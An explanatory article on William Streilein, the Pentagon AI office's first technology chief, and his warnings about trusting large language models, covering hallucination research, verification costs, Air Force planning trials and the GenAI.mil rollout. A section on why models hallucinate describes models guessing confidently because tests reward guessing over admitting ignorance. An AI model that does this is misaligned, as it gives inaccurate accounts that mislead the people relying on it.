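# William Streilein on the risks and trustworthiness of generative AI for defense

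## Streilein, his office and the arrival of large language models

William Streilein is a researcher in AI and cyber security who served from 2022 to 2024 as the first chief technology officer of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) set up the CDAO in 2022 to speed the military's adoption of data, analytics and AI. ChatGPT appeared during Streilein's first year there, and he often spoke in public afterward about generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content in response to a request. He focused mainly on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Streilein wanted the military to try them and held that people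 had to check their output. When he left, his office was still working out how much checking each task needed.

### From Lincoln Laboratory to the Pentagon

Streilein came to government from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that MIT runs for the Pentagon. Potomac Officers Club's *William Streilein*, a speaker's biography, lists 23 years there, preceded by nine as a software engineer at private firms. He has a doctorate in cognitive and neural systems from Boston University and a master's degree in electronic and computer music. At Lincoln he led a group that worked on cyber security and the analysis of network traffic, and he later applied AI to biosecurity, health and human performance. According to his official biography, CDAO's *Dr. William (Bill) Streilein*, he also chaired an academic workshop on AI assurance, the work of showing that an AI system does what its users need, so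 he had probably thought about that problem well before LLMs made it urgent.

In March 2022 he became chief technology officer of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office (JAIC, 2022). The center was soon absorbed into the CDAO, whose creation Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had ordered the previous December. The CDAO also took in the Defense Digital Service, the office of the chief data officer, and Advana, a platform for data and business analytics. Hicks's memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), made the new office responsible for data and AI strategy and policy. The office was also to break down barriers to adoption inside the Pentagon, build shared digital infrastructure, and spread proven tools.

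The CDAO reached full operation on 1 June 2022. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's AI data office fully operational as leadership posts filled*, listed Streilein among the office's senior staff under Craig Martell, who had run machine learning at the ride-share company Lyft. Demarest also listed Jane Pinelis as chief of AI assurance, and FedScoop's *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office* adds that Diane Staheli led a division for responsible AI. Streilein was one of several people in the office positioned to speak on whether AI could be trusted.

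But he was often the one outside audiences heard. Vincent reported in *CDAO's first tech chief Bill Streilein exits for academia* that when the CDAO announced his return to Lincoln Laboratory in August 2024, its leadership credited him with shaping the Pentagon's thinking on generative AI and called him "often the face of CDAO". This supports reading his talks as a guide to the office's views, though farewell statements are usually generous. Under Hicks, the office reported directly to the deputy secretary. It has since moved under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, as Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes.

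### Task Force Lima

The CDAO was not designed with LLMs in mind. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, six months after the office became fully operational, and by the following summer Hicks wanted a single group to work out what the technology meant for the military. On 10 August 2023 she founded Task Force Lima, the CDAO group that studied generative AI for the Pentagon until December 2024. Her memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the reason plainly enough: models could now generate content with a detail and "apparent coherence" that had once required a human author, and this brought both new opportunities and significant new risks. It set five tasks:

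- speed up promising generative AI projects;
- join scattered research and development efforts into one community, so that units could learn from each other;
- evaluate solutions across doctrine, organization, training, equipment, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy, which is the Pentagon's standard checklist of what may have to change when it takes on a new capability;
- educate staff and build a culture of responsible use;
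- coordinate the Pentagon's dealings on the subject with other agencies, allies, universities, civil society and industry.

The task force could recommend policy but not make it. Streilein did not lead it; the CDAO's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate chaired the group, and a Navy captain, M. Xavier Lugo, was its mission commander. The Department of Defense's press release, *DOD Announces Establishment of Generative AI Task Force* (2023), attributes its stated concerns to Martell, who worried about poorly managed training data and about adversaries who would use the technology themselves or try to disrupt American use of it. Streilein's role was to explain the effort to outsiders and to promote one of its planned products, a "maturity model" for rating LLMs.

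### How an LLM produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its developers start with a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer feeds the function a stretch of text, compares the predicted next token with the actual one, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual token would have scored higher. After a vast number of repetitions, the function can take any sequence of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and return a probability $p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$ for every token that might follow. Developers usually then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing it.

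To answer a request, the software converts it into tokens, computes the probability of each possible next token, and adds a likely one to the end of the text. It repeats the last two steps on the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end.

Suppose an officer asks when a little-known unit moved to its present base. After the words "The unit moved in", the most likely tokens are those of a month or a year, because that is what follows such words in the training text. If the training text gave the true date many times, that date will probably score highest. If it gave the date once or never, the function still assigns a probability to every token and the software selects one. The result is a date in the right format and tone that may well be wrong, because the basic loop has no step for looking up the answer. The wrong date also becomes part of the text used to predict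 the next tokens, so the model may go on to give a reason for the move that fits that date.

Such an output is a hallucination, meaning that the model's statement is fluent and plausible but false or unsupported by its sources. Lack of support matters in office work because a model asked to summarize a document can add a claim that is typical of such documents but doesn't appear in this one. Even if the claim is true, the summary misstates what the document says.

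The CDAO's own working materials explain the problem in much the same way. *Maturity Model Opening Remarks* (Streilein, 2024) opens a slide deck for a working session that February. The deck also contains slides from other presenters, including one at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, so its technical explanations may not be his. One unsigned slide calls LLMs "ballistic" because they emit one token after another and are hard to correct in flight, whereas an image generator repeatedly refines the whole picture. This is a fair description of a single pass but too strong for a complete system, in which software can send a draft back through the model or test it against a database, as later slides sketch. Another slide traces hallucinations to the models' lack of underlying "knowledge" and proposes supplementing them with databases of facts.

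At a conference in March 2024, Streilein said that many users do not understand that LLMs are "really just an algorithm predicting words based on context" (Breaking Defense, *'Useful' or 'dangerous'*, 2024). This correctly describes how LLMs generate text and explains why a fluent answer is no evidence of a true one. But prediction can require more than the word "just" suggests. To predict the next line of a sound technical report well, a function has to capture much of what the report is about. A slide in the February deck makes a similar point, calling LLMs "big statistical regressions" over human writing but adding that this writing includes most of the major components of science and literature. Users can infer from the mechanism that errors are possible, but finding out how often they occur requires measurement.

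### A technology to try out

Streilein had formed his general view of AI before he became interested in LLMs. His best-known line comes from a talk to an audience of mostly government contractors. "It's a capability, it's a technology. It's not SkyNet," he told them, referring to the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, according to ExecutiveBiz's *CDAO CTO William Streilein*. The article dates the talk to 6 October without giving a year, but GovEvents' listing for the event, *CTO Forum* (2022), shows that it was 2022. He was speaking about AI in general, almost two months before ChatGPT's release, so the remark should not be read as a judgment of chatbots or the risks of later models.

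In that talk, he counted lack of trust among the biggest obstacles to adopting AI. He proposed to overcome it with training and with toolkits that would show potential users that AI was a utility and not a threat. By March 2024 he was also worried that a human-like interface could lead people to rely on an LLM too much. The two positions are consistent if the aim is trust that matches what a system can do, but his emphasis did change, at the same time as the technology.

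Streilein saw hype as another obstacle. "We are plagued by hype that stands in our way," he said in Honolulu in early November 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Sees Data as a Product Amid AI Development*. He complained that it keeps people from seeing AI as a technology, one that "makes sense of data". He opens both the February 2024 deck and an earlier one for industry, *Accelerating AI Adoption for DoD Decision Advantage*, with two statements, one calling AI the most important invention since the printing press and the other calling it nothing more than hype. He asks listeners which they agree with but does not give his own answer on the slides.

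He advised the Pentagon to experiment with AI. At a Navy technology conference covered by Federal News Network, he said it should not expect AI to be "right off the shelf ready to use like a toaster" and had to bring the technology in, try it and learn. ExecutiveGov (2024) carried remarks from the same talk that February. The CDAO was supposed to use feedback from users to decide what to change in the next version of a tool. At another event, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD Tech Leaders Highlight What's Next in the AI Wave*, he said he preferred "iterate and learn" to the software industry's "fail fast", and he wanted each trial to produce a working capability.

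This method is harder to apply to LLMs than to toasters, because users can report a fault only if they notice it, and a hallucination looks like a good answer. Feedback from people who cannot tell the difference will show whether they like a tool but cannot establish its accuracy. Experiments like those Streilein recommended therefore need expert users or a separate test of the output. His office's work on a maturity model was partly an attempt to provide such a test.

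All this depended on data. AI "cannot do anything without data", he told a conference in 2023, as quoted in GovCon Wire's *CDAO CTO William Streilein Stresses Importance of Data & AI Implementation*. His idea of data quality included where data comes from and how it is eventually used, as well as complete fields and little noise. He thought industry was ahead of the military in AI largely because its data was in better shape. He also urged officials to treat data as a product with customers rather than as an asset, because people hoard assets. In June 2024 he still described sharing data with companies and allies as more a policy problem than a technical one, as Vergun (2024) reported in *DOD, Partners Find Data Sharing Challenging*.

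Some of this applies to an earlier kind of AI. In Honolulu, Streilein named data labeling as the biggest and most expensive challenge ahead. People must mark what each piece of sensor data represents before an algorithm can learn from it. With an LLM, a company outside the Pentagon has already done the training, mostly on unlabeled text. This raises a different data problem. In the same talk, Streilein asked how the military could engage with such a powerful model if "we can't share our data with it".

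### The record of his views

Streilein has published more than 30 papers and chapters on subjects such as machine learning and cyber security, but his views on generative AI in defense seem to be recorded only in talks. Most of the evidence is short press reports that quote a few sentences each. Where two reporters covered the same talk, they agree closely. For example, GovCon Wire's *CDAO's William Streilein Talks Upcoming LLM Maturity Model* has the March 2024 remark about predicting words almost exactly as Breaking Defense does. The two slide decks on LLMs add some detail, though bullet points rarely show the reasoning that connects them.

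His position also influenced what he said. Streilein's job was to promote adoption, and he often did so in front of companies that hoped to sell to the Pentagon. In his slides for industry, he asks for partners and mentions a small-business program, run from his own office, with $23 million to spend in the 2024 fiscal year. ExecutiveBiz, which reported the "SkyNet" talk, also hosted the event. His reassurances are what one would expect from someone in that job. His warnings about LLMs deserve somewhat more weight because they made his job harder, but caution was also official policy, and he joked in 2022 that his employer could be called the Chief Digital and Responsible AI Office.

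Since leaving, he has returned to biology. At a security summit in 2025, he said that generative AI systems were up to four times better than doctors at certain diagnoses, but that the finding had important caveats and needed further validation (Zoldi, *The Intersection of AI and Biosciences*). In the same talk, he warned that easier biological design tools lower the barriers for malicious actors, and that an adversary who corrupted digital biological data could mislead diagnosis and disrupt drug trials. His last known public statements on the use of LLMs in military work date from 2024.

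## The risks he saw in language models

Streilein publicly warned that people trust LLMs too readily, that prompts can carry sensitive data out of the Pentagon, and that people can use the models to create disinformation. He said the most about trust, and most of the later evidence also concerns it.

### Misplaced trust

"I think they're amazing. I also think they're dangerous," Streilein said of language models at a conference on 21 March 2024, according to Breaking Defense. He attributed the danger to their human-like interface. Older AI tools typically returned a score, a label or a box drawn around a vehicle, which few people would mistake for conversation. A chatbot answers in sentences, and people are used to judging a speaker's competence partly by how coherent the sentences are. Coherence is a nearly worthless cue with an LLM, so a user who relies on it may act on a false answer as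 readily as on a true one.

The February 2024 slide deck that Streilein opened describes the harm in more detail, though the relevant slides are probably by other presenters. According to one slide, LLMs are easy to start using and have many applications, so their output can spread quickly. Overreliance on faulty output becomes riskier as the stakes rise. The same slide also lists sensitivity to prompts as a problem, since a small change in wording can change the output a great deal. Someone who asks once and gets a confident reply can't tell whether a slightly different question would have produced a different one.

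Streilein's remedy was a rule: "the LLM is not an oracle, its answers always have to be verified." The rule allows no exception for easy questions or for models with a good record, and checking takes time. He also favored education. In June 2024 he described courses for senior leaders at MIT, Johns Hopkins and the Naval Postgraduate School which, in Vergun's account, help to dispel the mystery around AI. But he presented those courses mainly as a way to help leaders bring AI into the Pentagon.

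### Tool or teammate

On 1 May, six weeks after the "dangerous" remark, Streilein told an audience at a software company's forum that "AI is not a tool, but a teammate" (GovCIO Media, *DHS, DOD Officials*, 2024; date from GovEvents, *Adobe Government Forum*). Until then he had insisted that AI was a technology. He changed his description, he said, because people can now "converse with our data". In March, he had called the models dangerous because they converse like humans. His office's February deck had listed anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a thing as a person, among the issues to consider when people work with LLMs.

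The two positions can be reconciled. In the same May talk, he said that agencies should not cede control or responsibility to an algorithm, and that "you are accountable as the human making the decision." On this reading, "teammate" means that the model sorts data and drafts text while a person decides and answers for the result. "Human-machine teaming" is also a standard term among military researchers for people and automated systems sharing a task, and the February deck uses it that way. The deck says that a model's social cues can make such a team more or less effective, so it doesn't treat anthropomorphism as purely a fault.

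Calling a language model a teammate still conflicts somewhat with the habit of checking that Streilein had asked for in March. A teammate is useful largely because people do not check everything a teammate says, so anyone who took the word literally would check the model less.

Accountability determines who answers for an error but doesn't make the error easier to see. Lawyers sign their filings, know how to look up a case, and can be punished by courts for false citations. Yet *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026. These cases show that professional liability doesn't guarantee that lawyers will check, though not how often they fail to. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation, and argue that LLMs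 invite it by producing articulate advice with precise details. The word "tool" would have suited Streilein's warning better.

### Leaked prompts and disinformation

In a webinar on 14 December 2023, Streilein said that a prompt sent to a large outside model "has basically been leaked", MeriTalk reported. The model runs on a company's servers, so an analyst who wants a summary of a sensitive report has to send the report there. The company may keep a copy, which an employee or intruder may read, and it may train a later model on the text, although the prompt does not change the model that answers it. Sending classified text does harm even if the company keeps no copy, because the text has reached a system that is not authorized to hold it.

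His short-term answer was to experiment only with unclassified, non-sensitive data. This was a serious restriction because many of the nearly 200 use cases his office had collected involved sensitive data. The CDAO was therefore looking into what it would take to host its own model at several classification levels. The Pentagon keeps separate networks for unclassified, secret and top secret material, so each level would need its own copy of the model and the hardware to run it.

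Cost is one likely reason for his interest in smaller models. He called the largest ones "incredible in their capability" but thought some use cases might need less, and he found the Pentagon's work on small models for focused applications "very promising". A smaller model has fewer adjustable numbers and needs less computing power, which makes it easier to install on a closed network, but it usually holds less general knowledge. Streilein did not say how small a model could be, and he admitted his office did not yet know which model was right.

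Streilein's diagnosis held up, but the Pentagon has since moved toward a different solution, and its main remedy has been to bring companies' models onto its own secure networks. When Task Force Lima closed, the CDAO (2024) recommended limiting research and development to tasks that commercial products could not handle, and adding computing capacity in classified clouds and on the Pentagon's own premises. On 1 May 2026, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors authorized for its highest-classification networks from one to eight. Getting models running on the Pentagon's own hardware is slow. Kane and Chaudhry estimate that security approval of its computing facilities takes six to eighteen months, and more than two years for classified or complex systems, while leading models change every few months.

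Information can also leak within a closed network. Two people with the same clearance may not be allowed to see each other's files, but a model with access to both sets could reveal information from one person's files to the other.

Streilein's warning about disinformation, false content spread to deceive, was much briefer. GovCon Wire's report on the March 2024 talk gives it one sentence and mentions no remedy. LLMs are useful to propagandists because they produce plausible text at very low cost, whether or not it is true. A threat slide in the February deck lists automated social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), attacks through social media, and "exquisite personalization" of messages. His rule about verification is little help here, because the person running the model wants the output to be false. Martell had already raised hostile use of the technology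 when the Pentagon founded Task Force Lima, and Streilein seems to have added little.

### Why models hallucinate

Streilein said that trusting an LLM is dangerous because it only predicts words. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that the first stage of training, in which a model learns the distribution of a large body of text, tends to produce errors whether or not the model generates text word by word.

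Their proof links generating a statement to the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Use the model as a judge that accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

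Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the test set that it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training distribution. Standard training keeps $\delta$ small. The middle term is also small for a fact such as a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. A model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate many false ones.

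For facts like these, which follow no pattern, the model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The date a little-known unit moved to a new base is the same kind of fact.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 paper extends, defines truth only by the training distribution. If a model learns from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a correct one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than the minimum they derive.

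The day after Streilein's March talk, Martell told Congress that it was an open question whether hallucination would ever go away. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is inevitable only for base models, which have been through just the first stage of training. A system that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be of limited use. They cite other theoretical work finding that a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

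They blame the persistence of hallucination after later training on the way developers test models. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

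$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p>t$. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

### Error rates since 2024

When Streilein gave his warnings, language models could get most questions wrong on a factual test. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites a 2024 test by Dahl and colleagues in which GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of questions about federal court cases and Llama 2 on 88%.

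Language models have improved rapidly since then on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The test subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize a model for declining to answer, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero in November 2025, and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13 out of 100. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, even though the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

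Models with similar scores can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly and scores 46, which implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Excluding partial answers, roughly one in four of Fable's answers is wrong, compared with one in fourteen of Carbon's. Fable recalls more facts but guesses far more often when it lacks one. These figures are for the previous version of Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November.

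Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so a model can do well on it by declining to answer whenever its confidence is low. In September 2026 the lowest rate the firm listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined most questions. This somewhat supports Streilein's interest in small models, because a model that declines questions outside its narrow job is safer than one that guesses.

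In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry used older figures when they wrote that frontier models hallucinate on 27 to 85% of short factual queries. The figures come from HalluLens, a benchmark published in 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

Progress is less clear on some other tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models writing code name software packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish malware under the invented name. Five models got between 3.6 and 5.0% of package mentions wrong, while the best model in a comparable 2024 test got 3.6% wrong. None of the five was among the strongest models available by the end of 2026. *HalluScore* (2026), which uses Arabic questions chosen to provoke errors, found that every model it tested made errors on questions with false premises, while plain knowledge questions caused the fewest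 errors. An officer who asks when a unit moved is asking a question with a false premise if the unit never moved.

All these tests require a model to supply facts itself. In much office work, the model is given a document to read, and models do better at this. *HalluWorld* (2026) placed models in small artificial worlds, including chess games and computer terminals, where the correct answer to every question was known. Leading models made almost no mistakes about information directly in front of them, but they still made errors when the answer depended on earlier observations or the effects of an action. Summarizing one short report resembles the easy case, while combining a long file of reports into a forecast resembles the harder ones. The models also tended to favor statements they found in their surroundings over what they had observed directly, so a summary could be faithful to its source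 document and still repeat a false claim from it.

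## How much trust different military uses need

The military needs to know more than error rates to decide where to use LLMs, because the same mistake does far more harm in some jobs than in others. Streilein's office began by inviting units across the Pentagon, in the autumn of 2023, to submit their favorite uses for generative AI, and by 14 December it had nearly 200. According to MeriTalk, Streilein was still trying to work out which "would be appropriate in the state of the technology", since in defense "the consequences are perhaps higher".

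By March 2024 the count had passed 200. In a talk covered by Breaking Defense, Streilein said the most promising use cases were in the back office, where staff have many forms to fill in and many documents to summarize. He ranked intelligence analysis next. Analysts already work with incomplete and unreliable reports and routinely double-check them. He seems to have used different criteria for the two, favoring back-office work for its large volume of text and analysis for having people who will check the output. Neither report of his talks mentions scores or trials, so the ranking may have been a judgment rather than a measurement.

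Operational uses do not appear in that ranking. The closest statement on them comes from Streilein's office rather than from Streilein himself, in an unsigned slide from the working session he opened in February 2024. According to the slide, "deploying kinetic munitions requires much higher confidence than military planning" (kinetic munitions are weapons such as bombs and missiles), and the Pentagon should decide in advance how much of each task to automate. Streilein's own opening slides suggest that he did not intend to limit AI to office work. They chart its adoption across office work, operations and warfighting, and mark a possible target beyond the current frontier.

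### The cost of checking an answer

If a person has to verify every answer, as Streilein wanted, checking time becomes part of the price of using an LLM. At the February session Blair Johnson, of the Georgia Tech Research Institute, presented a simple model of that price. A person asks the LLM for an answer, checks it, and tries again until an answer is acceptable. If each answer has the same independent chance $p$ of acceptance, the person needs $1/p$ tries on average, and the expected time is

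$$T=\frac{t_m+t_v}{p},$$

where $t_m$ is the machine's time per answer and $t_v$ is the time a person takes to check it. The LLM saves time only if $T$ is less than $t_h$, the time the task takes by hand. The break-even acceptance rate is therefore $(t_m+t_v)/t_h$. Johnson supplied timings for three tasks, which give these results:

| Task | By hand | Machine | Checking | Break-even $p$ | Speed-up if $p=1$ |
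|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a short script | 5 min | 3 s | 30 s | 0.11 | 9.1 times |
| Ten-page summary | 45 min | 20 s | 30 min | 0.67 | 1.5 times |
| Extracting entities from a case note | 34 s | 3 s | 34 s | never | 0.9 times |

Someone writing scripts can reject eight answers out of nine and still roughly break even. For summaries, two answers in three have to be acceptable. Entity extraction means picking out items such as names and places, and checking the list takes as long as making it, so even a perfect LLM would slow the person down. (One of Johnson's charts has break-even labels of 3 in 100 and 43 in 100, which do not follow from this formula and these timings. The labels on his next chart, nine scripts or 1.5 summaries in the time it takes to do one by hand, do.)

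These numbers fit poorly with Streilein's ranking, because summarizing documents, one of his two examples of promising office work, gains little in Johnson's table. A better LLM would not change this much. If the LLM worked instantly, the break-even rate for summaries would barely change, and if it never made a mistake, the job would still take half an hour with a proper check. Skipping the check would cut the job to 20 seconds. Checking accounts for most of the time that an LLM could save on this task, so people have a constant incentive to break the verification rule.

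Johnson acknowledged that his data came from a few fairly skilled people, that real users get tired or bored between attempts, and that $p$ is hard to measure because it varies with the person and the prompt. He expected less skilled people to save more time, since doing the task unaided takes them much longer than checking an answer.

### Errors that the checker misses

Johnson's formula stops the clock when the person accepts an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Including the missed errors takes one more term. Suppose that a share $e$ of answers contain a serious error, that the checker misses a share $m$ of those, and that the checker accepts every sound answer. Then $p=1-e+em$. If each missed error does harm $H$, measured in the same units as working time, the expected total cost is

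$$\frac{t_m+t_v+e\,m\,H}{1-e+em}.$$

If 10% of answers contain errors and a checker misses a fifth of them, about one accepted answer in 46 is wrong. If the answer is a paragraph in an award nomination, $H$ might be an hour of embarrassment and correction, and the LLM is still worth using. If it is part of a plan for an air strike, $H$ can include deaths, which far outweigh a few saved minutes. This term separates operational work from office work. Judging LLMs by time saved leaves this term out, so a careless checker, who accepts more answers, raises $p$ and makes the tool look more productive.

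Craig Martell, Streilein's superior, was in effect talking about $m$ when he testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee the day after Streilein's March talk. "It takes a very high cognitive load to validate the output," he said. He expected LLMs to work best at "helping experts be better experts", and thought it dangerous to let novices use them to replace experts. Representative Matt Gaetz was skeptical, saying he found "a lot of novices showing capability as experts" once they had access to these models. Martell replied that he was "totally on board, as long as there's a way to easily check the output".

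Johnson's reasoning supports Gaetz on speed, because novices have the most time to save. But novices find an LLM so useful because they know less, which also makes them likely to miss its mistakes. What Gaetz had observed cannot settle the matter, since fluent text looks expert whether or not it is correct. His view is more convincing where checking needs little expertise. For example, almost anyone can run a script on some test files and see whether it sorts them. Martell's condition that the output be easy to check is therefore a better guide than Gaetz's division between experts and novices. Martell also thought that one check before adoption would not be enough. Washington Technology's *Pentagon's outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024) reports his view that operational AI would need continual testing and retraining as circumstances change, and that measuring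 the value of models over time would be his successor's "biggest charge".

DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) describes an infantry corporal who used the Pentagon's chatbot platform to write standard operating procedures for his company. It covered points he had not considered, and his superiors praised the result. But he warned that users must proofread and fact-check everything, which is presumably hardest for points they had not considered themselves.

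### Office work with high stakes

Using generative AI in the back office first makes sense if errors there do little harm and are easy to spot. But they can be hard to spot, as the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's IT, found in 2024 when it tested an "AI concierge" to help its staff find the policies they had to follow. Steve Wallace, the agency's chief technology officer, said in Breaking Defense's *Show me the data* that the LLM couldn't tell from the dates, as a person could, that a new policy had replaced an old one. It sometimes applied the current policy and sometimes the obsolete one, often depending on how the user had phrased the question.

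Wallace had also asked an LLM how many directors his agency had had, and it answered about 1,700, which anyone would question. The concierge's mistakes were worse in practice because the obsolete policy was a real document that had once been correct. The agency's officials wanted LLMs to answer from verified official sources and link to them. A link helps here only if the user opens it and looks for a later version. That check is quick, and software could probably do most of it by removing superseded policies from the collection.

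The Pentagon also uses LLMs to write reports that Congress requires by law. Emil Michael, its research and engineering chief, said that loading the relevant papers into GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial LLMs, produced a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said his team had called one such report its best in five years. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, notes that the quality of the work remains unproven, and Glassman's team was judging its own report.

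As a rough test of Michael's figure, Johnson's model implies that 200 hours could not fall below about 135 if checking a report took the same share of the original effort as checking a summary does in Johnson's table. Reports may be much quicker to check than to write, especially if most of the 200 hours goes on gathering and rearranging old material. If they are not, five hours leaves too little time for the verification that Streilein wanted. According to TechRadar's *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*, Michael regards these reports as repetitive and little read, and staff must review the text before submitting it. Having few readers limits the harm from an error but also makes it less likely that someone will notice it.

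Some paperwork directly affects safety or secrecy. Personnel who spoke to DefenseScoop wondered whether they should use LLMs for risk assessment worksheets, which identify hazards at places such as rifle ranges, and who would be to blame if an unnoticed mistake injured someone. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot that will use AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Although this work is clerical, marking one document wrongly could release a secret.

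### Plans for a strike

The Air Force has tested AI on planning, which requires less confidence than munitions, according to the February slide. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a trial called DASH-2, held in Nevada in the summer of 2025, in which teams of people with AI tools competed against teams without them to match aircraft and weapons to targets. The developers had two weeks to build the tools.

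In a trial, an algorithm produced a proposed plan in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. But Major General Robert Claude, a member of the group that ran the trial, said the algorithm's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Some proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, for example. He described the errors as subtle, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that subtle errors take more expertise to catch. Claude expected longer development to reduce the errors but wanted a person to keep checking the plans "for the foreseeable future".

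The U.S. Air Force was more upbeat in its official release, which rated the software's accuracy as on par with people's. The two accounts are compatible, because people also make bad plans. The release also mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time and would have exceeded 90% with a single adjustment. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At 70% validity, about 90 of those 300 would be faulty. A planner who spent the full 16 minutes checking all 300 would have about three seconds for each. In practice, planners would probably look at only a handful, and the software would strongly influence which ones they saw.

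The machines did much better in the next trial, DASH-3. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% for people, who took around 19 minutes. The organizers observed no hallucinations. The colonel in charge explained the gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The scenario was deliberately unfamiliar to the staff and put them under stress, and the company behind the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all the briefing data for it. He said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

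DASH-3 also provides little evidence on whether the tools had overcome the earlier problem with clouds. The simulation could not fully include weather, so, according to Henley, the organizers introduced its effects by hand. These accounts do not identify which tools were LLMs, so the trials are evidence about AI planning in general.

They do make the slide's distinction between planning and munitions less clear. A plan that pairs a weapon with a target is one approval away from a strike, so an error that the approver misses has the same consequences as an error in the strike itself. At the conference where the DASH-2 results came out, Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programs, said he favored narrow uses in which operators still have a good sense of what the answer should look like. In the model above, he wanted to keep $m$ low by choosing tasks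 that people can check.

### From the back office to targeting

Use of LLMs has since spread far beyond trials. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its staff and contractors on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying that by late September, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million personnel had used the platform and about half a million were using generative AI nearly every day. At the start of the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 were using generative AI of any kind. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher number from the same week. The officials may have been counting different things, but on either figure more than half the workforce has tried the platform.

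Guidance came more slowly. In his launch memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to start using AI immediately and said "It should be your teammate". Streilein had also used the word "teammate" in 2024. Users told DefenseScoop that week that they had received no formal training and few rules beyond a ban on uploading personal data. One defense official complained that the Gemini tool drew on stored web pages by default and that the average user would not know to turn this off. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the platform until someone told him "in what specific workflows" it belonged, a question Streilein's office had set out to answer two years earlier.

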